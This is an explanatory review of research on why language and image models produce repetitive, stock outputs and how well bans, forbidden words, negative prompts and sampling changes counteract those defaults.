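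The optimisation method can also narrow the output even when the ratings are unbiased. In the solution that Zhang, Yu and colleagues use, training multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by exp(difference in reward / β). If two jokes start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.2 and β is 0.1, the joke with the higher reward ends up with 88% of their combined probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the optimal result of this kind of training is often a concentrated set of answers, including when correct answers all earn the same reward. Equal rewards leave the ratio between two answers unchanged, so a correct answer that starts out rare stays rare.

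Researchers disagree about the role of the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward, since a model gains nothing on average by dividing its answers between two equally good options. On this account, the penalty only counteracts the loss. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise reports that variety in planning tasks kept falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserved some variety but lowered accuracy on the training tasks.

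These claims are compatible with those of GX-Chen and colleagues, because a penalty can slow the narrowing and still leave a narrow target. The OLMo 3 results are harder to reconcile with these claims. Variety rose slightly during the reinforcement-learning stage of the Think branch, even though its developers used no KL penalty there. RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, but it was also much less accurate than the finished models. The theory describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, and actual training may stop long before that.

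Synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, best explains the loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning works like text prediction, so a model that learns from narrow examples will give narrow answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* supports this account with experiments in which supervised fine-tuning could either increase or reduce a model's variety, moving it towards that of the target data. If the examples come from one or two models that have lost variety, the new model will learn to imitate their narrow output. This could also explain the loss of variety in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples.

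Shared data would explain why models from different companies repeat the same things. Hamilton and Mimno think it likely that all current models learned from preference data like that of OLMo 3, and any developer that trains on WildChat passes on some of ChatGPT's habits. The four models appear to share many story elements but use them at different rates. The name Elias appeared 10,752 times per million words in stories by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and only 9 times in those by Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini favoured Mara, and OLMo favoured Elara. Lighthouses were common in all four. The shared data may have introduced these elements, and each company's own training may have determined which ones its model used most, but only the companies have the records that could confirm this.

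## Tests that forbid the expected word

If training makes one answer far more probable than the rest, an instruction to avoid that answer has to overcome the training. Researchers can test whether it does by asking a question with an obvious one-word answer and forbidding that word. Unlike a request to "be original", this test is easy to score and lets researchers measure beforehand how strongly the model favours the forbidden word.

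### Familiar phrases with new endings

The best-known early test of this kind is the Memo Trap, in which a model must end a famous phrase in a new way. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model passes if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", so random guessing would score 50%. People who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with the intended answer every time.

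The Memo Trap was one of 11 winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports that accuracy fell steadily with size in most of the model families tested. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that when the prompt conflicts with text learned in training, larger models rely more on the training text. Larger models have also memorized more famous phrases.

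Most models in the contest were base models, which often follow instructions poorly, but post-training did not reliably help. In a related task, models had to repeat a sentence with a deliberate mistake, and larger models corrected the mistake more often. This tendency was stronger in two of the post-trained families.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that the decline did not continue indefinitely in Google's PaLM models. On the Memo Trap, the largest model, with 540 billion parameters, did slightly better than the next size down, though still worse than chance. Models with at least 8 billion parameters did better when given a worked example with step-by-step reasoning than when given the same example without the reasoning.

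More recently, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, let a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer freely and searched its answers for the two endings. The model gave the memorised ending in 67% of cases and the requested one in 30%. It dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

The same study shows that the model could have followed the instruction more often. Lou and colleagues compared the model's internal state when it read a plain question with its state when a false statement came first, such as "The capital of France is Lyon." They used this difference to steer the model towards the information in the prompt. Although the difference came from questions about facts, steering with it raised the share of requested endings on the Memo Trap from 30% to 53%. It also lowered the model's accuracy on the Memo Trap phrases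 from 100% to 91% when the prompts contained no conflict.

### Giving the instruction more weight

Another way to counter a model's tendency to repeat familiar text is to change how the program chooses the next token. *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding* (Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak, 2024) builds on the observation that an instruction may shift a model's probabilities without changing its most likely answer. Suppose a prompt asks for the alphabet without the letter D, and the output so far is "A B C". D may still be the most likely next letter, but the instruction has probably made E more likely than it would otherwise be.

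Prior-aware decoding amplifies that shift. The program runs the model once with the full prompt and once without the instruction, then combines the two scores for each token:

adjusted score = score with instruction + α × (score with instruction − score without instruction).

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and 0 leaves the model unchanged. At a temperature of 1, this is equivalent to

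p(adjusted) ∝ p(with) × [p(with) / p(without)]^α.

In an invented example, the instruction lowers the probability of D from 99% to 90% and raises that of E from 1% to 10%. E is now ten times as likely as before, but the model would still usually write D. The adjusted probability of E is 55% when α is 1 and 93% when α is 2.

Douglas and colleagues tried the method on eleven models and four sets of tasks, which did not include the Memo Trap. With α at 2, it improved results for 41 of the 44 pairings of model and task set. On tasks like the alphabet example, Llama 2 13B's chance of a correct answer rose from 41.2% to 58.8%.

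Another task is closer to a request for originality. The model must produce a sequence that alternates between two symbols "but ending unexpectedly". After A, B, A, B, A, the correct next symbol is another A. Llama 2 13B gave the unexpected symbol a probability of 4.1%, which the correction raised to 46.5%. But for a version of GPT-3.5 that was already better at this task, the correction lowered the probability from 28.5% to 24.4%.

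The method only works if someone can separate the instruction from the rest of the prompt and has access to the model's scores, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. It also amplifies everything the instruction changes. If the word "original" makes a stock answer more likely, as the request for names from every culture did with Hiroshi, a stronger correction would make it even more likely. This is a prediction, because Douglas and colleagues did not test open-ended writing.

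### How strongly the model expects the word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) is the most detailed study of forbidden words. It uses 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer each, such as the capital of France or the last word of "Spill the beans". The prompts include idioms, facts, common sense, descriptions and surreal scenes. Rana tested every prompt on a language model that had not seen the intended answer, and kept only those the model answered with that word.

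Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 7 billion parameters. The model answered each question in one word, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt that included the ban, 40,000 in total.

The study's main measure is semantic pressure, the probability that the model would give the forbidden word if nobody had forbidden it:

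P₀ = Σ P(spelling v | prompt) × P(word ends | prompt, v).

The sum covers different ways of writing the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". The second factor excludes cases where "Paris" is only the start of a longer word, such as "Parisian". A pressure of 0.9 means the model would normally give the word nine times out of ten.

The higher the pressure, the more often the model broke the ban:

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
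|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana summarises the relationship with a logistic curve:

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)).

At a pressure of 0.1, the expression −2.95 + 2.76 × P₀ equals −2.67, which gives a violation rate of about 6%. At 0.9, it equals −0.47, which gives about 39%. If the model had ignored the ban, it would have used a word with a pressure of 0.9 about 90% of the time, so the instruction substantially reduces the use of words that the model would otherwise be very likely to use.

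The curve describes averages and is a poor guide to individual prompts. Two words with the same pressure can have very different violation rates.

The test is also harder than most requests for original writing. If someone asks for the capital of France and forbids "Paris", no correct one-word answer remains, so the model must either break the ban or give a wrong or evasive answer. A request for a story that forbids a lighthouse still leaves many good settings, so the violation rates probably overstate how often a model would break a ban when writing a story.

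### What happens when a ban fails

Rana calculated P₁, the probability of the forbidden word with the ban in place. The difference P₀ − P₁ shows how far the ban lowered the word's probability. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's answer still contained the word when the model chose the most likely token at each step. Of the 2,500 prompts, 624 failed.

Among words with a pressure of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from how success and failure are defined, because a word normally has to remain probable to appear in the most likely answer. Still, the ban tended to remove either almost all of a strongly expected word's probability or little of it.

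Banning a word that the model had not expected could make the word more likely. Among the 62 failures with a pressure below 0.2, the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. In the 942 successes with the same low pressure, it lowered the probability by only 0.02, because the probability was already low. When the two groups are weighted by size, the ban did not reduce the average probability of these words.

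This effect is a form of priming, in which mentioning a word makes it more likely to appear. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, or about 16% of all prompts. Priming therefore does not explain most failures. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to keep the word out. In the remaining third, the ban had little effect.

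### The last six layers

A language model calculates the next token in a series of steps called layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes the information at each position separately. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27.

Rana used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after any layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. The forbidden word had almost no probability until layer 22. Over the last six layers, the probability of strongly expected words reached 0.86 when the model failed to avoid them, compared with 0.94 without the ban. When the model succeeded, the probability peaked at around layer 25 and fell to 0.22 by the end.

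In the final layer, the feed-forward network raised the score of a strongly expected word by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The feed-forward network therefore accounted for most of the difference between failures and successes.

These measurements show where successes and failures diverge, but not why. To test for causes, Rana took 250 prompts with the ban and replaced the model's internal state at the last position before the answer with its state from the run without the ban. Doing this in layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. In successes, replacing the state after layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, so the late layers carry the effect of the ban.

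The largest reported effect, a rise of 0.38 after layer 27, adds little to the evidence. No layers remain after that point, so the replacement reproduces the model's prediction without the ban. The lack of any effect in early layers does not show that they do not process the instruction because, as Rana notes, later layers can still read the instruction from other positions in the text.

In failures, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, as if the ban had been promoting the word. But the 250 prompts came in equal numbers from each level of pressure, while most failures in the full set involved strongly expected words. The sample therefore overrepresents low-pressure failures, where priming is most common.

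Greater attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" does not predict that the model will break the ban. Rana found this pattern in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. In the first version of the study, Rana had not checked whether the signs of failure also appeared in successes. For the current version, Rana corrected this and several other errors and reran every experiment.

### White bears

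The idea that forbidding something makes it harder to avoid comes from psychology. In *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (1987), Daniel Wegner and three colleagues asked people to say their thoughts aloud while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever it came to mind. They kept thinking of it anyway. When later asked to think of a white bear, these people did so more often than people who were asked to from the start. Psychologists call this increase a rebound.

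Wegner's explanation involves two mental processes. In the first, people search for something else to think about, which takes effort. In the second, they monitor whether the unwanted thought has returned, which keeps it easy to bring to mind. If they also have to do a demanding task, such as remembering a long number, the first process weakens while the second continues.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for a similar effect in nine openly available models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each of their 5,000 prompts introduces a topic and forbids a word, such as "Eiffel" in a text about a trip to Paris. Up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text then follow, which are related to the topic, grammatical but nearly meaningless, or a repetition of what came before.

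The researchers did not count forbidden words in finished texts. They measured the word's probability as the next token and compared it with its average probability after the longest distracting passages:

rebound = log₂ P(word, after this much text) − average log₂ P(word, after the longest texts).

A rebound of 1 means the banned word is twice as likely as in the comparison. Most models showed a rebound immediately after the ban. The rebound was strongest with text related to the topic and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none.

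The comparison makes these results hard to interpret. A word that has just appeared is often more likely to appear again than one that appeared a thousand tokens earlier, whether or not anyone forbade it. A passage about Paris also makes "Eiffel" more likely without any ban. Mann and colleagues conclude that longer distracting text strengthens the rebound, but their measure has to average about zero for the longest texts because those texts are the baseline.

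They also compared prompts with and without the ban, which is a better test. But removing the ban also removes the forbidden word from the prompt. To separate the effect of forbidding a word from that of mentioning it, researchers would need a third prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it. Rana's experiments did not include such a prompt either. Wegner's experiment avoided this problem because both groups had heard about the bear.

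The analogy with people is therefore loose. Mentioning a word can make it more available to a model, much as it can for a person, but neither study found that models have a separate checking process like the one Wegner proposed. Distracting text also differs from a demanding second task, because it comes between the instruction and the answer instead of competing for effort. Wegner's rebound appeared after people could stop suppressing the thought, whereas the models remained under the ban throughout.

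### Why the two studies point to different layers

Mann and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that cause the rebound. Attention in each layer is split into many units called heads. The researchers disabled heads one at a time and measured how the probability of the forbidden word changed. Typically, 15 to 20 heads out of more than 1,000 accounted for at least 80% of the effect. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to suppress the word, and the heads that promoted it most strongly were in layers 12 to 17. Layers from 20 onwards generally had smaller effects.

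This seems to contradict Rana's finding that layers 22 to 27 matter most, but the two experiments tested different things. Disabling a head affects how the model processes the whole prompt, including the forbidden word and the words around it. Rana changed the model's state only at the last position before the answer, which would miss earlier processing elsewhere in the prompt. Mann and colleagues also examined only attention heads, while Rana found the larger difference in the feed-forward networks.

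Both findings could therefore be correct. Heads in the middle layers might carry information about the forbidden word to the end of the prompt, where the late layers turn it into a prediction. No one has tested this account in a single model. Layer numbers are also hard to compare between models that differ in depth and training.

The disagreement about priming has a similar explanation. Mann and colleagues present the rebound as the usual result of a ban, while Rana found that the ban raised the word's probability in only about one prompt in six. Rana compares each prompt with the same question without the ban, which is more useful for someone deciding whether to include one. This comparison also suggests that the risk of priming is greatest when the model was unlikely to use the word anyway.

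For this reason, Rana recommends describing what to avoid without naming it, for example by forbidding all cities instead of "Paris". The study did not test such wording. A broader description may be harder to follow, because the model must infer which words it covers.

### Do newer models still fail?

In ordinary writing, 2026 models rarely break a ban on a single word. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt asked for a text that met one to twelve requirements, such as an exact number of sentences or a forbidden word. Simple programs, rather than a language model, checked the results.

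When avoiding a word was the only requirement, the models did so 98% of the time on average, compared with 87% when there were eight or more requirements. Compliance with most other requirements fell much more as the list grew. For example, the models nearly always wrote the right number of paragraphs when that was the only requirement, but did so only 40% of the time across all the prompts.

These figures are not directly comparable with Rana's, because Vasileva did not measure how likely the models were to use the forbidden words without the ban. A model writing about renewable energy can avoid the word "violin" more easily than the word "energy". The high success rate shows that current models usually follow a simple ban, but not how well they would follow a ban on the word they were most likely to use.

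Avoiding a forbidden letter was much harder. The models succeeded only 47% of the time, even when this was the only requirement. A common letter occurs in so many words that the model has to keep avoiding it throughout the text.

In some of these failures, the model used the forbidden letter while talking about the ban. GPT-5.5 failed 58 times with a forbidden letter, and 50 of those failures were explanations of why the task was impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 146 times, 46 of them because it restated the rule. But across all 15 models, about three quarters of the failures were real attempts that contained the letter.

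*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the words a model is likely to use. It is based on the game of Taboo, in which players describe a target word without using five forbidden words that would make it easy to guess. The study gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two small open-weight models. When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, only 34% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions followed the rules. When the prompt listed the words and forbade them, 91% did.

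Naming the forbidden words therefore helped far more than it hurt, even though the model would often have used them otherwise. This is consistent with Rana's results, which also show a large reduction for strongly expected words. The model also has many more ways to avoid a forbidden word in a description than in a one-word answer to a factual question, where it may have none.

The other model, GPT-OSS-20B, followed the rules in 97% of its descriptions when it could reason first, and in only 72% when it could not. This fits the improvement that Wei and colleagues found on the Memo Trap. A model that reasons can consider the forbidden words and possible substitutes before it starts the answer.

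Candussio and colleagues also enforced the ban with a program outside the model, which set the probability of the tokens of forbidden words to zero at each step. This raised Gemma's share of valid descriptions to 98.5%. Nearly all the remaining descriptions failed because they contained the target word itself, which the program had not blocked.

In a third method, the researchers identified Gemma's internal features associated with the forbidden words and pushed the model away from them as it wrote, without mentioning the words to it. Only 56% of these descriptions followed the rules, which is better than with no intervention but much worse than listing the words in the prompt.

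It is unclear which method produced the best descriptions. When Gemma guessed the target from its own descriptions, the first token of the right word was among its ten most likely guesses for 11% of the descriptions written with the forbidden words listed in the prompt. The figure was 17% when a program let Gemma write freely but made it back up and choose again whenever it completed a forbidden word, and 21% with the internal method. All three figures are low, and the models were much worse at guessing than people, so the differences are weak evidence of how useful the descriptions would be to a human player.

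Models still sometimes write the forbidden word, but this has become much less common when only one word is forbidden. The Memo Trap and *Semantic Gravity Wells* show how serious the failure can be in small models when one answer is strongly expected. No one appears to have published results from similar tests on the leading models of 2026.

### One word or everything typical

A ban on one word specifies exactly what the model must avoid, and a program can enforce it. If the model is asked to avoid everything typical, it has to infer what is typical of the genre, the subject and its own earlier answers, and a program has no list of words to block.

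A single text also gives a model many chances to be typical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story involves ten independent choices, such as the hero's name, the setting and the ending. For each one, the model makes the stock choice 80% of the time. Even if a request for originality halves this rate to 40%, only about 0.6% of stories (0.6¹⁰) would avoid all ten stock choices.

Vasileva found this kind of accumulation with explicit requirements. Failures were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every requirement fell quickly as the list grew. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, met 98% of requirements when given one at a time, but when given seven at once, it met all of them less than half the time.

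A ban can make a model's answers more alike across conversations, even when the model always obeys it. Suppose a model compares time to a river 50% of the time, a thief 30% and a healer 20%. Two users then have a 38% chance of receiving the same comparison. If a ban removes the river and the other two keep their relative shares, the thief rises to 60% and the healer to 40%, and the chance of a match rises to 52%. The names that models substitute for banned favourites show a similar shift.

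A request for originality is in one respect easier to satisfy than a ban, because it leaves many good answers and does not name a particular cliché, which could prime the model to produce it. The models in *AlienBench* did very well at inventing creatures unlike any on Earth, but that prompt gave them a clear reference, life on Earth. "Avoid clichés" refers to a much vaguer set, and the clichés of chatbot fiction partly differ from those of the published fiction in the training text.

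## Requests for unusual or unfamiliar images

Image models also have strong defaults that can override even a precise request. When a user asks for a watch that shows 2:35, many models draw one that shows 10:10, the usual time in watch advertisements. This failure is easier to verify than a clichéd plot because anyone can check where the hands point.

### Clocks and wine glasses

An image model learns from pictures paired with text. If most photographs of watches show 10:10 and few captions mention the time, the model learns what a watch usually looks like but has little chance to learn which hand positions "2:35" refers to.

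Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, considers it plausible that the default comes from training photographs, but did not test this. The study measured the default itself, in pictures of three identical clocks by 52 models. With no time in the prompt, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 most current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in three different ways:

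| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | no target | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of each hand in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words plus a drawing of the dials (18 models) | 75% | 2% |

Describing the hands in words worked no better than giving the time in digits, but adding the drawing helped a great deal. MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct images to nine out of nine, so it was able to draw these times but did not do so from text alone. Some of the gain may have come from the drawing's flat, simple dials, which several models also copied and which may be easier to draw.

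The models' tendency to draw clocks at 10:10 explains only part of their failure to show the requested time. When the prompt gave the time in digits, the models got 309 of 540 clocks wrong, and fewer than half of those showed 10:10. Ideogram 4.5 seldom drew 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, yet none of its images were fully correct when the prompt gave one. Seedream 5 Pro drew 10:10 on 24 of 27 clocks when the prompt gave no time, but got every image right when it gave one.

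The tendency to show 10:10 resembles high semantic pressure in a language model. The other difficulty is specific to images, because the model has to convert a written time into the angles of two hands. In a pilot study, six images had the requested time written on the dial, for instance in the date window, but their hands still showed 10:10.

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports the same default in four models. The prompts asked for various times, but 10:10 was the most common, appearing on 26% of the readable clocks by Flux.1 and 48% of those by Flux.2.

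The evidence about wine glasses is much weaker because it consists of anecdotes rather than controlled tests. Users have often complained that image generators drew a half-full glass when asked for a full one. In *Why Can't ChatGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one commenter points out that restaurants rarely fill a wine glass to the brim, so training photographs seldom show one. *Expert comment*, from Liverpool Hope, a British university, gives a similar explanation. Another forum commenter reports that the problem disappeared when a newer model replaced DALL-E.

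### What newer models can draw

Recent models have overcome many earlier failures. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) repeated 17 requests from November 2024 and found GPT-4o much improved by July 2025. Davis allowed the model three attempts at each picture and described what was wrong after a failure. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o drew five odd scenes correctly on the first attempt, including a fox wearing lipstick and a llama with a bell on its tail, while an earlier model had managed only three. In Cazzaniga's experiment, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time from text alone.

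Success with one kind of unusual picture doesn't guarantee success with another. Google's Nano Banana Pro got none of nine clock images right from digits, but it was the best of 14 models at drawing worlds with altered laws of nature in a test by Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*. For 1,092 scenarios, they compared an ordinary prompt with one that changed a law and spelled out what the result should look like. With Gemini-3-Pro as the judge, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

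| Models | Ordinary prompt | Altered law, result spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Four closed models | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Ten open models | 0.66 to 0.83 | 0.21 to 0.48 |

The scoring exaggerates the drop for weaker models, because an altered scenario automatically scores 0 if the ordinary version scores below 0.5.

Lei and colleagues also tested whether naming an object leads models to produce its familiar picture. When they replaced names in the altered prompts with descriptions, all ten open models scored higher, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. Names are therefore at most a small part of the problem, and the descriptions may have helped just by adding detail.

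### Writing "without a shoe"

Image models often draw an object they are told to leave out. In *Do not think about pink elephant!*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw abstract ideas without some unrelated object, such as wisdom without a shoe. The object appeared in about 76% of the images. Naming it was probably the cause, since few pictures of wisdom would otherwise contain a shoe, but the researchers did not run the same prompts without the object's name. Asking for a different object instead of the banned one raised the success rate from 24% to 48%.

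Hwang and colleagues trace the failure to CLIP, the component that turns the prompt into a vector, or list of numbers. They compared CLIP's vectors for phrases of the form "love not cat" with combinations of the vectors for the separate words. The phrase vectors were much closer to "love" plus "cat" (a cosine similarity of 0.79) than to "love" minus "cat" (0.27), so the word "not" does little to remove the cat.

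When an image model draws something the prompt told it to leave out, its training captions are a likelier cause than its attention mechanism. Captions describe what a picture contains and rarely mention what it lacks, so a component trained to match captions with pictures gets little training in what "not" means. Some researchers argue that attention cannot subtract one word's meaning from another's, but language models also use attention, and current ones usually obey a ban on a single word.

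Having a language model rewrite the prompt doesn't necessarily help. In one example, the language model that prepares prompts for DALL-E 3 expanded "draw love, without white bear" into a long description that still mentioned white bears, and a white bear appeared in the image.

Later models still have this problem. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of prompts, such as one that described an ambulance on a road and one that said there was no ambulance. They scored how much less visible the feature was under the second prompt, with 1 meaning complete removal. Three open models scored between 0.020 and 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09.

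These automatic scores probably understate how often the models succeed. In a sample of pairs from two open models, people judged 6.2% to be clear successes, compared with 0.5% for the automatic score. But they also found the unwanted feature in 87% of the images, so the models do usually fail. The study did not include the GPT 2.5 models that drew the clocks correctly.

Open models did better when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", than when it used "no" or "not". This fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that naming a substitute helps, since an opposite and a substitute both give the model something to draw.

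Gautam and colleagues compared prompts that negated a feature with prompts that asked for it outright. They found almost no cases in which the feature appeared only when the prompt negated it. This does not rule out the white bear effect, because neither prompt left the feature unmentioned.

### How a negative prompt works

Many diffusion models accept a separate negative prompt, which lists unwanted things without the word "no". At each step, the model estimates the noise to remove. In ordinary guidance, it makes one estimate with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference:

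estimate = e(empty) + s × [e(prompt) − e(empty)].

Here s is the guidance setting. Prior-aware decoding uses the same kind of formula for text. A negative prompt simply replaces the empty one:

estimate = e(negative) + s × [e(prompt) − e(negative)] = s × e(prompt) − (s − 1) × e(negative).

At a common guidance setting of 7.5, the program multiplies the estimate from the main prompt by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the estimate from the negative prompt. If the negative prompt is "elephant", each step steers the image away from what "elephant" would produce. The text component only has to represent an elephant, which it does well, whereas writing "no elephant" in the main prompt requires it to represent the negation too.

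Negative prompting can fail if the main prompt also names the unwanted thing. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) gives examples from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 in which the main prompt included the statement that a pink elephant "cannot be seen anywhere" and the negative prompt was "A pink elephant". Elephants still appeared, probably because naming an elephant in the main prompt counteracted the negative prompt. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often this happens.

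### Famous characters from generic descriptions

A generic request can also return a specific, familiar character. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. The paper tested 50 famous characters on the image model Playground v2.5. Descriptions of about 60 words that never named the character still produced it about 48% of the time, compared with about 60% when the prompt was just the name. Five keywords that often appeared beside the name in a large collection of image captions worked almost as well as a full description.

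As with a language model's stock answers, the likely cause is that most of the training pictures that match "videogame plumber" show Mario.

He and colleagues then tried to prevent the copies. They had a language model rewrite each character's name as a more generic description, as DALL-E does, and also added negative prompts. The table gives the average number of the 50 characters that an automatic judge recognised:

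| Negative prompt | Name as prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting the prompt alone left nearly half of the copies, because the new description may keep details that identify the character. The description for Mario, for example, kept the bushy mustache, red cap and blue overalls. Adding specific negative prompts removed most of the remaining copies, and the images still matched the general request, such as one for a cartoon mouse.

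The negative prompt "Copyrighted character" had no clear benefit, just as telling a language model to avoid clichéd names did not help. It names a category with no particular look, so the formula has little to subtract. The effective version requires someone to know in advance which character is likely to appear. He et al. also did not check whether the new plumbers resembled one another, so one stock figure may have replaced another.

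### Pictures of descriptions of pictures

Small defaults can add up when models work from one another's output. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had SDXL draw a picture and another model, LLaVA, describe it in at most 50 words, then used the description as the next prompt. They ran 700 loops of 100 rounds each, using 100 very different opening prompts and seven temperatures for the descriptions. One loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

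The researchers sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palace interiors. The exact number means little, because the sorting method puts every description in some group, and when the researchers analysed each temperature separately, they found between 14 and 20 groups. But the same scenes recurred from unrelated starting points and at every temperature.

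Each description omits details, and the image model fills the gaps with whatever is typical. If an unusual detail had a 95% chance of surviving each round, it would have only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 rounds. A loop therefore makes defaults look much stronger than they would in a single picture.

In a comparison of four describing models and four image models, the choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from round to round, and the choice of image model for 0.2%. The drift therefore comes partly from the language model. The instruction to use "vivid, artistic terms" may also have favoured dramatic scenes.

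Hintze mainly blames the training images, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. The article adds that loops of up to 1,000 rounds sometimes switched suddenly from one generic scene to another. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also found that successive images in such loops generally became similar by the second round. It compared images within a loop, so it measured how fast a loop settles but not whether different loops reach the same scenes.

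### Web pages that resemble one another

The link between captions and pictures cannot explain the repetition in *Design Creativity Bench*, because its 15 models are language models that wrote web pages as code. Each model produced 160 designs, and all of them met more than 90% of the criteria in the briefs. A program compared the pages' layout and colours on a scale where 0 means identical and higher scores mean less alike. Pages that two models from different companies made for the same brief scored 0.592 on average, while a model's page and a human designer's scored 0.764.

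The benchmark also paired briefs that had the same goal but came from different kinds of business. The average distance between a model's designs for the two briefs was 0.581, compared with 0.902 for human designs. GPT-6 Astra scored lowest on this measure, called creative range, although its designs differed most from those of other models. Someone who used it every day would therefore find it repetitive, even if it looked original in a comparison of models.

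The human figures may overstate the gap because the two human designs in a pair could come from different people, and the designers could adapt examples from online galleries. The researchers work for Kombai, which sells AI tools for this kind of design. None of the prompts asked for an unusual design, so the results show only the models' defaults.

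## Experiments with prompts and sampling settings

Most users can change only the prompt and, with some models, the sampling settings, because they cannot retrain the model. Several such changes make the answers much more varied, and the most effective ones do not rely on using the word "original" in the prompt.

### Stories from ten models

Thennal D K and Hatzel tested whether models repeat whole stories, not just words and names. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people post story ideas for others to write up. For each prompt, they chose two popular human stories of 200 to 300 words that had appeared within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have influenced the other. Ten models then each wrote two stories per prompt. Four were large models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2; three were open models with about 30 billion parameters; and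 three were versions of OLMo 3 7B.

In each comparison, a judge picks which of two candidate stories is closer in narrative to a reference story for the same prompt. The main analysis used 53,240 of these three-story sets. GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, and a program compared the embeddings of the summaries. On a test of 100 sets, this method agreed with people 82% of the time, while people agreed with one another 86% of the time.

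When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, the method picked that candidate between 80% and 90% of the time for nearly all the larger models. When people had written both the reference and one candidate, it picked the human candidate only 30.8% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that who wrote the candidate made no difference. Thennal D K and Hatzel call these rates self-similarity, but they measure how often the method picked a candidate, not how closely the candidate resembled the reference.

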